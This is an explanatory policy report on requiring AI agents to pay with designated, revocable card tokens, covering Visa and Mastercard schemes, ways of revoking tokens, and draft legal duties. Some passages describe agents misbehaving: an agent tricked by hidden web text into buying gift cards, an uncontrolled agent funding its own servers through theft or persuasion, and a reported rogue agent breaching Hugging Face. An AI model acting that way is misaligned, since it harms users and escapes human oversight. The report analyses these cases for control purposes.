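# Requiring AI agents to pay with designated credentials, or letting them use ordinary cards and accounts

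## How AI agents pay today, and what a designated credential adds

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks, including purchases, with little or no step-by-step human approval. A person describes what they want, such as a flight, a pair of shoes or an hour of computing time, and the agent finds a seller and pays. Since 2025, the card networks Visa and Mastercard have offered payment credentials designed for agents. Each credential belongs to a particular agent and is marked as an agent's, and a bank can switch it off without affecting the owner's card.

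Some people see that switch as a way to stop a harmful agent from spending. But an agent can also pay with an ordinary instrument, which is any means of payment without such a mark, such as its user's own card. People disagree about whether the law should require agents to use designated credentials (the marked kind), whether the card networks should decide this in their own rules, or whether agents should stay free to pay with whatever their users have.

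### The parties to a card payment

An online card payment involves five parties. The payer buys something from a merchant. The acquirer is the bank or firm that processes card payments for the merchant, and the issuer is the bank or firm that gave the payer the card. The network carries messages between the acquirer and the issuer and writes the rules that both follow. When the payer submits the card details, the acquirer sends an authorisation request through the network to the issuer, which approves or declines it within seconds, according to FF News.

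These parties see different information. The merchant sees the basket, the delivery address, the card details and some information about the visitor's browser. The acquirer sees the card number, the amount and the merchant's identity, and the network sees the same for every payment it carries. The issuer knows who the cardholder is and how they usually spend. It also sees the amount and the merchant's name, but usually not what was in the basket.

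### A purchase with the user's own card number

Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for black running shoes in size 10.5 and sets a limit of $150. In the simplest arrangement, she gives the agent her card number, expiry date, security code and billing address, or lets it use a browser that already stores them. The agent opens a shop's website, adds a $120 pair to the basket and fills in the guest checkout form, which is for buyers without an account at the shop. The shop passes the details to its acquirer, which sends a payment request through the card network to her bank. The bank approves the payment because the card is valid, the seller is a shoe shop and the amount fits her habits.

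Nothing in those details shows that the buyer is software. The merchant may suspect it from the way the visitor moved through the site, but the acquirer, the network and the issuer never see the visit. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, describes the same problem across online services, where agents often act indistinguishably from their users and so leave gaps in accountability. The problem is greatest with agents that operate a browser or a whole computer, because they bypass the controls built into services' programming interfaces. An undeclared agent is one that pays with an ordinary card or account and gives no sign of being an agent.

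Some payment processors give the agent a one-time virtual card number, which limits what a thief or a faulty agent could spend. A virtual number is still an ordinary instrument unless the issuer marks it as an agent's. Mastercard regards such numbers as a temporary measure and backs full tokenisation instead, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*, an account of the company's earnings call for the third quarter of 2026. Its chief executive, Michael Miebach, described the present arrangements on that call as a patchwork and said volumes were growing week by week but were not yet significant.

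### The same purchase with an agent-specific token

A payment token is a substitute for a card number that works only for certain uses and that the issuer can cancel without cancelling the card. Phone wallets already use tokens. Visa's tokens are random numbers with the same length and format as card numbers, so existing payment systems process them like any other card number. Visa can restrict a token to one device, one merchant or a set number of purchases. Visa issues tokens for agents through its Intelligent Commerce programme, and Mastercard issues them through Agent Pay.

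In Visa's version, the agent provider has to register before any user can enrol. The provider is the company or person that runs the agent or offers it to users. Visa asks for the provider's legal name, website, city, country and contact address, and either a business identification number or the details of its acquirer. It records the provider in its token system under the type "AI_AGENT". The provider also joins a registry, which Visa uses to check the agent's digital signature whenever the agent retrieves payment credentials. The provider needs Visa's approval before it moves from test payments to live ones. An intermediary can hold the token registration for many smaller providers, which then have no requestor number of their own, but it must identify the relevant provider in every call. When Mastercard (2025) launched Agent Pay, it also announced that registration and verification would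 come before payments.

The user now adds her card by entering its number, security code and billing address in the provider's application, which sends them to Visa and receives a reference to a new token. Credit, debit and prepaid cards can qualify. Visa tells providers to keep the token reference and not the card number, but the number passes through the provider's application once, so keeping it from being stored there depends on the provider following that instruction.

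The issuer then checks the user's identity and can approve the enrolment, decline it or require further proof that she is the cardholder. If it requires proof, the user picks a method her bank supports, such as a one-time code by text message or email, the bank's app, or a phone call. She then creates a passkey, a cryptographic key tied to her device, which she will use to confirm instructions later. Visa does not let the provider create a purchase instruction without a passkey unless Visa has approved an exception for that use.

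When she asks for the shoes, the agent turns her request into an instruction and she authenticates it. Visa's format requires a description, an amount above which Visa should decline the payment, and an expiry time. A preferred merchant, a quantity and a repetition such as "weekly" are optional. The protection depends on how tightly the user and the provider fill in these fields. One pair of shoes for up to $150 before Friday is a narrow instruction. The format also allows much broader ones. The guide's sample request, which uses placeholder values, has a threshold of $10,000, weekly repetition and a blank field for the preferred merchant, although the user's prompt in it mentions Best Buy.

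Once she has chosen a pair, the agent requests payment credentials, giving the merchant's name, country and web address and the exact amount. Visa checks the request against her instruction and supplies credentials for that merchant and amount. The agent pays, and the shop's acquirer sends an authorisation request as it would for any card. Visa then compares what the merchant is charging with what the agent requested, and the issuer approves or declines. The payment should therefore fail if the agent tries to spend $300 or pay a different shop. Matching the merchant takes some work because the identifier the agent supplies for a shop may differ from the one the acquirer sends. Visa lists a way of linking the two among the ancillary services the scheme needs.

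Companies can set similar limits on their own agents. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes Agent Pay for Machines, which Mastercard introduced in June 2026. A business issues credentials to its agents and sets what they may buy and how much they may spend, and the system enforces these limits when an agent pays. Antom, the merchant payment arm of Ant International, completed a pilot in Singapore in which an agent bought digital services under such limits. In a separate live consumer test, an agent bought a cup of coffee.

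### Who knows that an agent paid

The token can reach the shop the same way a card number does. Visa lets the agent enter it in the merchant's guest checkout form. Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (2025) similarly describes an agentic token "formatted for standard card payment fields", which agents submit through merchants' existing forms. This makes the tokens usable at shops that have done nothing to prepare for them, but an unprepared shop receives what looks like a card number and cannot tell from the form that an agent sent it.

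Visa knows when a token is for an AI agent because it issued the token to a requestor of the type "AI_AGENT". The issuing bank can know too, because Visa's token service can involve it in approving a token, notifies it when a token is created, and lets it look up the details of every token on its cards. Each bank decides whether its approval software uses this information. Acquirers are at an earlier stage. On 18 November 2026 Visa opened a programme with more than 140 participants in which acquirers and merchants test how to recognise and process these payments, according to Business News This Week's *Visa Advances Global Agentic Commerce*.

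When Mastercard launched Agent Pay, it promised that consumers, issuers and merchants would all be able to recognise an agent's transactions. A merchant with an ordinary checkout form needs a separate check to do this, one that verifies the signed requests an agent sends to the website. Without that check, the merchant can sell to a registered agent without knowing it. Mastercard proposes to run the check in the content delivery network, the outside service that delivers many shops' pages. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains its counterpart.

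Compared with a typed card number, the token mostly benefits the network and the issuer, which can now recognise a registered agent's payment. If a payment lacks the token's mark, the network still can't tell whether it came from a person or an undeclared agent.

### Revoking a token and blocking a card

Revocation means switching off a credential so that payments with it fail. If the agent starts ordering a pair of shoes every hour and pays with a token, the user can cancel the instruction, or her bank can suspend or delete the token. Mastercard's *Token Life Cycle Management* gives the procedure, which Mastercard wrote with lost phones in mind. A bank employee searches by the last digits of the card number, receives a reference for each token on the card, and suspends the right one. The bank can later lift the suspension or delete the token permanently. *Token Lifecycle*, from the card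 programme StraitsX, confirms that neither suspending nor deleting a token affects the card. Deletion needs some care because, under one setting, the token disappears from the cardholder's device but stays active on Mastercard's platform.

If the agent pays with the typed card number, the bank has no such choice, because the user's own payments and the agent's arrive under the same number. If the bank blocks the card to stop the agent, the user can't buy groceries with it either.

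A user who worries that an agent has misused her card number might ask for a new card. The old number then stops working, but an agent with a token may go on paying unless someone also revokes the token. This is because banks can move existing tokens to the new number, so that phone wallets keep working after a change of card. NovoPayment's *Life Cycle Management*, documentation from a payment processor, presents this as a convenience for cardholders, and Mastercard offers a similar function. In NovoPayment's system, cancelling the card outright deletes or deactivates every token on it.

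| Action by the bank | Agent that uses the card number | Agent that uses a token | The user's own payments by card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend or delete the agent's token | Continues | Stops | Continue |
| Replace the card with a new number | Stops, until it obtains the new number | Continues if the bank moves the token | Continue on the new card |
| Cancel the card | Stops | Stops | Stop |

In each of these cases, one bank acts on one customer's card. Visa, however, checks an agent's signature against its registry whenever the agent retrieves credentials, so removing a provider from the registry should prevent that provider's agents from obtaining new credentials for any cardholder at any bank. No one can do the same for typed card numbers, because no one has a list of the cards that a given provider's agents are using.

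### When revocation stops the agent

Switching off an agent's designated credential does not necessarily stop the agent from spending. A chokepoint is a point that an activity must pass through, so closing it stops the activity. A designated credential is a chokepoint for an agent's spending only if the agent has no other usable way to pay. A payment method is usable if the agent can get access to it, the seller accepts it, and it is quick and cheap enough for the purpose. For example, an agent can't use a bank transfer at a shop that takes only cards, but it could easily use a second card number stored in its files.

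In the shoe example, the condition holds if the provider kept only the token and the agent has no other way to pay. It fails if the user, tired of confirming purchases with her passkey, has also pasted her card number into the chat. The bank can revoke the token in both situations, so the outcome depends on what else the agent can use to pay. That varies a good deal with how the agent came to be harmful, and three cases cover most situations.

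**In Case A, a registered provider's agents malfunction.** A faulty update might make a popular shopping agent place every order twice, or hidden text on a web page might trick it into buying gift cards. The provider, the users and the banks want the payments to stop, and Visa or Mastercard has a record of the tokens.

**In Case B, a user directs an agent to do harm.** He might have it rent servers for a fraud. He can give the agent any of his cards or accounts. If he uses a designated credential, he can authenticate the harmful instruction himself, and the payment will pass Visa's comparisons because they test whether it matches what he asked for.

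**Case C: an agent acts outside anyone's control.** No user or provider directs it or can shut it down. It might run on rented servers that it has to keep paying for. Any token left over from its earlier work can be revoked. After that, it would have to find money and a means of payment without a willing owner behind it, for example by theft or by persuading a person to help.

An agent can move between these cases. A malfunctioning agent moves from case A to case C if it keeps running after its provider has tried to stop it. An agent that a user deliberately releases with money and no way to recall it starts in case B and ends in case C.

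## The case for a legal requirement, and how one could be written

A bank or card network can switch off an agent's designated credential, but it can't find the payments that the same agent makes with its user's ordinary card. The case for a legal requirement starts from this gap. In its strongest form, the argument runs:

1. As long as designation is voluntary, some agents will pay without it.
2. In an emergency, the authorities should be able to halt payments by agents without freezing the payments that people make themselves. They can do so only if banks can tell the two apart.
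3. A card network can bind only the firms that join it, whereas a law can bind every agent provider, bank and seller in a country.
4. The law should therefore require agents to pay only with designated credentials.

None of the lawmakers, advocates and researchers discussed below has proposed the full mandate in step 4. Each premise has supporters, but most of them focus on identifying agents in general, and few write about payments.

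### The premises and their supporters

Even users who mean no harm can have good reasons to skip designated credentials. Enrolling a card with Visa requires a bank identity check and a passkey, while pasting a card number into a chat takes a few seconds. A fraudster has a stronger reason, because a designated credential ties purchases to a registered provider and a verified cardholder. It is therefore hard to dispute that voluntary marking leaves gaps, although nobody knows how large they are.

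South wants to end the wider practice of agents acting as if they were their users. He recommends an arrangement he calls delegated authority, in which the agent proves what its user has allowed it to do and stays distinguishable from the user. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, makes the same point by comparing agents to cars in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*. He argues that drivers need licence plates so that the police, or anyone they hit, can find out who is responsible, and that agents have nothing similar.

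In commerce this idea is called "know your agent", a set of checks modelled on those banks run on new customers. Johnny Ayers, the chief executive of the identity company Socure, divides it into four tasks: establish who and what the agent is, confirm what it may do, keep someone accountable for each action, and monitor its behaviour against approved limits. In PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026), he argues that without these checks nobody can distinguish a legitimate shopping agent from a malicious bot that imitates one. Ayers's company sells identity checks, so he has an interest in this conclusion. But Mondaq's *Who Said 'Buy'?*, written by payments lawyers, also states that trusted and hostile agents look alike at checkout. Some advocates add that undeclared agents would be easier to spot once the honest ones declared themselves.

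Alan Chan and colleagues come closest to the premise about halting agents separately. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposed an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, partly because it may otherwise be unclear whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning one. It considered identifiers most warranted where a system could have a large impact, and gave financial transactions as an example. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discussed "agent channels", which would separate agents' traffic from other traffic. Both papers discuss identification in general rather than compulsory payment credentials.

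The same separation could be useful in payments. Suppose a hidden instruction on popular web pages works against a model that dozens of providers use, and their agents all start buying gift cards. Visa and Mastercard could suspend the tokens of agents that have them, but banks could stop agents that type in card numbers only by blocking the customers' cards. If all the agents had used designated credentials, no bank would have to block a customer's card.

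One objection is that the authorities should stop the model and leave payments alone. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI companies to shut down dangerous models. If a developer can stop its model everywhere, a halt on payments adds little. It adds more if copies of the model run on computers the developer doesn't control, or if shutting the model down would also interrupt a lot of work unrelated to spending. But an agent on an unsupervised computer is also the least likely to have complied with a rule requiring designated credentials.

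Some members of Congress also support the premise that only law can bind everyone. Lieu called for mandatory safeguards after an OpenAI agent went rogue during a security test in July 2026 and compromised the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* reports that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told a House hearing on 2 September 2026 that "agentic identity is crucial" and that an agent operating in finance needs a legally traceable person behind it. Network registration might not be enough because, according to Birch (2026) in *Trust Me, I’m an Agent*, it shows that a network knows the agent but does not give a seller legally recognised proof of whom the agent acts for and what that person has authorised.

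However, tracing a payment to a person doesn't require a designated credential. An ordinary card already leads to a person, because the issuer checked the cardholder's identity when it opened the account. The bank can't tell from the card whether an agent made the payment, or which agent it was. A rule against agents using anonymous prepaid cards and stablecoin wallets (accounts for digital tokens that track the dollar or another currency) could satisfy someone who, like Foster, wants only traceability. The stronger conclusion, that agents must use designated credentials, also needs the premise about a separate halt.

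The argument also depends on the assumption that everyone the law can bind will comply. This is reasonable for a company with an office, a bank account and a reputation. It is doubtful for a fraudster, who is already breaking more serious laws, and it fails for an agent that no one controls. So the argument is strongest in case A, where the provider would have marked its agents' payments if the law had required it.

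### Who the duty would bind

A statute can't place a duty on an AI agent because, as Birch points out, agents do not yet have money, rights or liabilities. The law therefore has to name people or firms. The four candidates differ in what they can know and how easily a state can punish them.

| Duty on | What this party can know | Whom the state can punish | Case A: malfunction | Case B: harmful user | Case C: no one in control |
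|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent providers | That the buyer is an agent, and usually how it pays | Companies easily; individuals and foreign firms with difficulty | Yes | Only if he uses a commercial agent | No |
| Users | Which cards and accounts they gave the agent | Identifiable people, in very large numbers | Partly | On paper | No |
| Issuers | Whether a credential has an agent's mark | Supervised banks | Payments with marked credentials | Payments with marked credentials | Leftover marked credentials |
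| Merchants | How a visitor behaved on the site and what it sent | Businesses of every size | If the seller recognises the agent | If the seller recognises the agent | If the seller recognises the agent |

A duty on agent providers might read: "A provider shall take reasonable steps to ensure that its agents pay only with designated credentials." The provider is the one party that always knows its agent is an agent. Card numbers have a fixed format and a check digit, so the provider can program the agent to recognize and refuse one that a user pastes into the chat. It can also stop the agent from using cards saved in a browser. A determined user could still hide a card number in a document, so the duty should probably require reasonable steps instead of a guarantee.

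This duty closes the gap in the shoe example, in which a user tired of passkeys gives her agent the card number as well. It does less in case B, where the user can get a lawful token and use it for fraud, though a bank or network that learns of the fraud can then revoke the token. He can also run his own agent, which makes him the provider and leaves compliance to the person least willing to comply. In case C there is no provider left to carry out the duty, although an agent that had never held an ordinary card number would at least have fewer ways to pay when it began operating independently.

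A provider duty depends on reliable registration. If the chain of authority starts with a shell company, Birch writes, the seller can't learn from the agent's signed credential who is really behind it. South describes a similar weakness in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. To make joining easy, its designers used a method that lets any software register itself and receive credentials, which has produced many anonymous clients. A law that required registration without checks on applicants would create the same problem.

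Users know which cards they have handed over, but a state could hardly prosecute everyone who has let an agent use a saved card, and most of them have harmed only themselves. Instead of fining users who give an agent an ordinary card, legislators could deny them refunds for the agent's mistakes. Such a rule would matter because the law is unsettled. In the UK, no specific guidance covers liability when an agent initiates a payment, according to Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation*, so it is uncertain who pays if an agent orders too much or misreads an instruction. A refund rule would lead careful users to switch to designated credentials. But it would fall hardest on people who didn't understand what they had agreed to, and it would not affect the man in case B, who does not plan to ask for a refund.

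Issuers are the easiest to supervise, since every bank already answers to a regulator, but they lack the information they would need to meet a strict duty. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference that even a bank that knows an agent made a purchase may see the amount but not what the shopper authorised. If the agent typed in a card number, the bank doesn't even know that an agent was involved. A law that fined banks for approving undeclared agents would punish them for missing something they can't detect, and they would probably respond by declining many payments from real people.

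A more modest duty on issuers could work. Each bank would have to offer designated credentials to any customer who asks, use the agent's mark when deciding whether to approve a payment, and stop payments promptly after a revocation. The duty could also require the bank to ask a customer who replaces her card before moving an agent's token to the new number. Small banks would object to the cost. Kathleen Kraninger, who heads the Florida Bankers Association, told the September hearing that community banks shouldn't have to build large-bank systems to validate limited, low-risk AI tools. She was talking about AI that banks use themselves, but the same reasoning would apply to a bank with few customers who use agents.

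Of the four duties, only one on merchants might reach case C without an owner's help, because even an agent outside anyone's control has to buy from somebody. The law would require sellers to refuse agents that don't present a designated credential. But a shop can recognise even a compliant agent only if it verifies agents' signatures, so every online shop would have to install that check before the duty could work. The check would still identify only the agents that sign. EU data protection law also limits how much the seller may ask. Birch argues that a merchant needs to know particular facts, such as whether the buyer is real, is an adult and agreed to the purchase, but should not learn everything about the person behind the agent.

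The provider duty makes sure that commercial agents have marked credentials, and the modest issuer duty makes sure that revoking those credentials works. Both require firms to act only on what they know. Together they cover case A and the part of case B in which the user relies on a commercial agent. Covering other cases depends on sellers, which is a reason to consider a duty on only some of them.

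### Narrower forms of mandate

A law could require designated credentials only for payments above a certain amount. This would exempt small purchases, and the threshold would not need to be high to exempt most of them. According to Birch, Meta has reported that purchases through its agent Muse average over $200. If the average were exactly $200, at most one purchase in five could cost $1,000 or more.

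India has similarly used a threshold amount for payments made without the customer's involvement. In 2022 its central bank set a limit of 15,000 rupees for most recurring payments. Once the customer has authenticated the arrangement, banks can process payments up to that limit without fresh authentication.

However, small payments can also cause harm. A faulty agent that places every order twice may never exceed the limit. An agent could rent a basic server for a few dollars a month, although the hardware to run a large AI model costs far more. It could also split a large order into small ones. Legislators might respond by counting an agent's total spending over a month, but the bank would then need to know which of the customer's payments the agent had made. The bank doesn't know this for undeclared agents, which was the reason for the law.

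The merchant duty becomes more practical if it covers only a few kinds of seller, those that sell sensitive goods. Cloud computing is the natural candidate, since an agent in case C needs computing power to keep running. There are far fewer cloud companies than online shops, and they hold an account for each customer, bill repeatedly, and can cut off a service after selling it. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

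An identity check tells the cloud company who is renting the server, though the company may not care whether a person or an agent filled in the form. Under a designation rule, the company learns that the renter is an agent, and a bank can stop the rental payments by revoking the credential. An agent in case C would have trouble passing the identity check because it has no identity of its own, but it could evade the designation rule by pretending to be a person with a card. The identity check therefore seems more effective for cloud computing. Smaller resellers and foreign hosting companies would need to be under the same rule, or the agent would rent from them.

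**A declared emergency.** Agents could pay as they liked in normal times, and a government could restrict them during a crisis. The AI Kill Switch Act is the closest existing example, although it concerns AI models, not payments. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, it would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Those companies would have to maintain the technical means to stop a model, end users' access, and suspend accounts or uses they deem risky. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for violations and $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order.

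A payment version with the same thresholds would apply to a few large developers. It would probably leave out many of the smaller companies that build shopping agents on someone else's model, though these are agent providers too. The trigger would also need careful wording. According to The Straits Times' *AI ‘kill switch’ Bill floated by US House lawmakers*, the bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as a risky action by the model that its developer did not intend. That describes case A well. Read literally, it might also describe case B, since few developers intend their agents to rent servers for fraud, but a single criminal customer shouldn't be grounds for a national halt.

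The larger problem is that an emergency power needs some duty that applies beforehand. If agents are using ordinary cards when the emergency begins, a government can't order banks to stop agents' payments, because the banks can't tell which payments those are. Enrolling every agent and its user then would take too long. The lightest duty is probably a requirement that providers be able to stop their own agents from paying by any method, which is close to what the AI Kill Switch Act would already require of the largest developers. A power to halt marked payments through the banks would require agents to use designated credentials in normal times too, which is the full mandate.

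### What counts as an agent's payment

All of these duties need a definition of "agent". South defines agents as "identified and authorized software" that uses language models to interact with outside resources. This suits a guide for people who build agents properly, but it would be a mistake in a statute, because an undeclared agent is neither identified nor authorised and would fall outside a law meant to cover it.

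A better definition might depend on who made the decision: *a payment is an agent's payment if an AI model chose the seller, the amount or the time of payment, and no person approved the payment after seeing the seller and the amount.* The second half borrows from UK rules on strong customer authentication. These require banks to verify the payer with two independent elements, such as a password and a phone, and also require that the payer know the amount and the payee, as Solicitors Journal explains. The definition gives the following results in five awkward cases.

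A payment made with browser autofill is easy to classify as the person's. The person chooses the goods and presses "pay". The browser only copies in an address and a card number, and no AI model chooses anything. If an AI agent operates the browser and presses the button, the payment is the agent's, although the shop receives exactly the same details either way.

A scheduled subscription is also the person's own payment, because she agreed to the seller and the price in advance and no model was involved. If an agent took out the subscription without her approval, every charge still results from the agent's choice, even though the seller collects the money each month without further action by the agent. The definition rightly covers these later charges. If it covered only payments that an agent submits itself, an agent could sign a long server contract once, and the monthly charges would fall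 outside the definition.

A purchase is harder to classify when an agent fills the basket and a person presses "pay". If the person has seen the seller and the amount, the payment counts as theirs. If they have only confirmed an instruction, such as running shoes for up to $150, they have seen neither the final seller nor the final amount, and the purchase is still the agent's. This seems the right place for the line, but a provider could avoid the requirement by adding a button that users press without reading. South expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents multiply and warns that they will approve them by reflex. A tricked agent could also replace the shoes with gift cards at the same shop and price, so the seller and amount would look correct to the person approving them.

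The definition is hard to apply to some company purchasing software. It excludes a script that follows a rule such as "order 100 boxes if fewer than 20 remain", which involves no AI model, and includes a program that asks a language model to choose among suppliers. It is less clear whether it covers a company that uses a model only to read invoices and pass the amounts to its payment software. The model doesn't choose the amount, but if it misreads an invoice, the company pays the wrong sum. South counts automated workflows that use language models among his examples of agents. Many companies would have to check their accounting software to find out whether the law applied to them. A company that pays its suppliers by bank transfer would also need a designated form of bank transfer, since the Visa and Mastercard tokens work only on cards.

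The open-source agent on a home computer clearly falls within the definition, but the law would have the least effect on it. The owner is both user and provider, and a hobbyist may lack the business details that Visa requires of providers. Unless an intermediary registers him, a strict mandate would bar his agent from buying anything. If he ignores the law, his agent pays with his card from his own computer and internet connection, so no one outside his home sees anything unusual.

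In nearly all of these examples, the answer depends on something that happened inside the user's or provider's software, such as whether a person saw the amount before the payment went out, and someone has to prove it after a dispute. The lawyers writing in Mondaq doubt that anyone can always prove what a consumer authorised an agent to do, and they advise companies to write access to agents' logs into their contracts. A workable statute would therefore have to require providers to keep timestamped records of what the user approved and what the agent did.

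The law would also have to define which credentials qualify. If it named the card networks' tokens, it would oblige people to buy from two companies and would exclude bank transfers and stablecoins. It could instead list the required properties: the credential belongs to one agent, can be traced to an identified person or firm, shows banks that an agent is paying, and can be switched off separately. Any bank, network or stablecoin issuer could then offer a qualifying credential.

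### What governments had proposed by late 2026

The US Congress had discussed agents' payments several times by the end of 2026, mostly without specific proposals. The 2 September hearing at which Foster spoke, the House Financial Services Committee's *Strengthening the American Economy* (2026), was about the economy in general. The witnesses included the heads of the New York Stock Exchange, the Florida Bankers Association and Circle, which issues a dollar stablecoin. Heath Tarbert, Circle's president, argued that agents need payment systems that are fast, programmable and always on. Asked what would have happened without American rules on stablecoins, he said that agents might have used offshore dollar stablecoins with weaker backing. Agents could also turn to those stablecoins under a designation law that covered only domestic cards and banks. In PYMNTS' account of the hearing, Foster's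 demand for a traceable person came closest to designation, and nobody proposed a rule to implement it.

Foster had already asked in June whether the law was ready for a payment that "goes off the rails" because an agent did something unauthorised. Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, suggested that Congress and regulators consider the question carefully, according to the institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). At another House hearing on 2 December, the payments company FIS argued that when an agent's purchase goes wrong, the existing rules of the payment system it used should decide who is liable, PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026) reports. If Congress followed this advice, it would have less reason to create a special class of credentials, because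 card rules would settle disputes over an agent's card payment whether or not the payment was marked as an agent's.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is the bill nearest to a general identification rule. Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 9 September. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for finding every agent on an organisation's systems, verifying who built and operates it, monitoring it, and revoking its access at any time. The inventory of agents would be continuous and easily readable, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), and the standards would also cover tamper-proof logs, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

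As Gottheimer's office describes it, his bill would require only federal agencies and their contractors to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents, and other organisations would receive guidance. That is much narrower than his claim that the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country". His office mentions no provision on payments. The bill would also help organisations mainly with agents inside their own networks, whereas a shop or a bank has to deal with agents from outside. Still, a payment law could later use NIST's standards to verify who runs an agent. NIST had already begun an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Senator Mark Warner's bill instead deals with agents' access to online services.

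In the UK and the EU, existing authentication law affects agents more than any rule written for them. Solicitors Journal says it is unclear whether the bank should authenticate the consumer or the authority she gave the agent when the agent starts a payment. Several arrangements might satisfy the UK rules. The consumer could authenticate once and let the agent use a token afterwards, or she could list a merchant as a trusted beneficiary so that later payments to it need no further check. These rules make some use of tokens likely but do not require it. The journal also suggests, as advice on managing risk rather than a statement of the law, that firms may need technical and contractual means to suspend an agent immediately.

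The EU could build "know your agent" on its 2014 eIDAS Regulation. Under the regulation, member states recognise each other's electronic identity schemes, and electronic signatures and seals have a common legal framework. Birch thinks this could provide the proof of a principal's identity that card networks don't. The EU would still have to decide when sellers or banks must ask an agent for that proof. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one, but this duty protects people conversing with the system and doesn't require an agent's payments to be marked.

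Asian governments have adopted measures that resemble parts of a mandate. Since September 2025 China has required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, including machine-readable labels in file metadata, but this requirement doesn't cover purchases. Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. India's 15,000-rupee limit applies to recurring payments whether or not an AI model set them up, so it restricts some agents without requiring a definition of an agent.

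## The case for leaving designation to card network rules

Visa added AI agents to its rulebook before Congress held its September hearing. The law firm FBT Gibbons argues that the most important rules for purchases by agents may already exist in the card networks' operating regulations and technical standards rather than in statute. The case for leaving designation to the networks is that private rules will bring most agents, though not necessarily all, onto designated credentials sooner than a statute could. Most people will get their agents from companies that want purchases to go through at ordinary shops, and those companies have commercial reasons to accept Visa's and Mastercard's terms.

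### What the rules require, and of whom

Visa released its framework for agents' payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). FBT Gibbons says the Visa Core Rules now require identity verification that follows the specifications of Visa's Intelligent Commerce programme, and that the payment must use the token Visa issued for it. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, adds that the provider must register with Visa, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records. *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a newsletter from the technology company TinyFish, adds that the cardholder must acknowledge responsibility for the agent and that order confirmations must stay on file for 120 days.

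FBT Gibbons found that in April 2026 Mastercard's public Transaction Processing Rules still didn't mention agents, and that the company instead governed them through Agent Pay and related programmes. When someone disputes a Mastercard payment made by an agent, banks and shops therefore have to work out how older rules on stored cards and authentication apply.

Visa's rules could be read as covering every agent that pays with a Visa card, or only agents whose providers have registered. Suppose the shoe buyer's agent comes from a provider that never registered, and it types in her card number. On the broad reading, the provider has broken Visa's rules by not registering. On the narrow reading, the rules set conditions for using Visa's programme and don't apply to this purchase.

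Neither FBT Gibbons nor Goodwin settles the point. Goodwin's wording favours the broad reading, because it describes a provider of agentic payments as the platform that lets users place orders through AI agents, and says such a provider must register. The requirements FBT Gibbons reports fit the narrow reading at least as well, since only an enrolled provider can obtain the token or follow the programme's specifications. The broad reading would also exclude some cardholders, because Visa accepts only cards enrolled in its Cloud Token Framework, the system behind these tokens.

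The difference matters less in practice than it first appears, because Visa has no direct authority over an unregistered provider. Visa describes its rules as governing the participation of its "financial institution clients", which are mainly banks, and it applies requirements to other firms through those banks. The rulebook Visa (2024) published two years earlier, for example, covers acquirers' responsibilities and liabilities in their agreements with digital wallet operators and marketplaces. But an unregistered provider whose agent types in card numbers needs no such agreement.

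The broad reading would still help Visa against a well-known company, but it would do little against a small developer Visa has never heard of. If a large AI firm openly sold an agent that typed in card numbers, Visa could point to a breach and pressure the bank that processes the firm's own subscription payments.

Goodwin notes that a bank may also restrict or forbid its customers' use of their cards with agents. Such a restriction would bind the user directly, unlike Visa's rules, but the bank would usually discover a breach only when something went wrong.

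### Why agents don't fit the existing categories

Card networks classify payments partly by who starts them. In a cardholder-initiated payment, the customer takes part at the moment of purchase and can prove her identity. In a merchant-initiated payment, the shop charges a stored card under an earlier agreement. A monthly subscription begins with a cardholder-initiated payment, and every later charge carries a reference to that first payment. Visa calls this reference the Original Transaction Identifier, and Mastercard calls it the Trace ID. According to Visa, it helps banks confirm that the customer consented and avoid unnecessary refusals.

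Now suppose the user tells her agent to buy the running shoes once the price falls below $100. The agent later finds them at that price while she is asleep, at a shop she has never used. If the shop treats the payment as started by the cardholder, her bank may ask her to confirm it, and she won't be awake to respond. If the shop treats it as started by the merchant, it needs a reference to an earlier payment, and there isn't one. FBT Gibbons concludes that the agent acts as neither the consumer nor the merchant, and that no network rule yet gives such payments their own category.

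This supports the case for private rules, because the categories exist only in the networks' rulebooks and message formats. A legislature could order agents to use tokens, but Visa and Mastercard would still have to decide how a shop labels the payment and what the bank does with the label. Legislators would also have to update the categories in their own laws. Stinson's *Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti Examine Compliance Challenges in New Agentic Payments Framework* (2026) points out that Visa's framework makes the agent provider an intermediary in the sale, while most regulation still assumes that the shop and the consumer deal directly.

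### Reasons to use a designated credential

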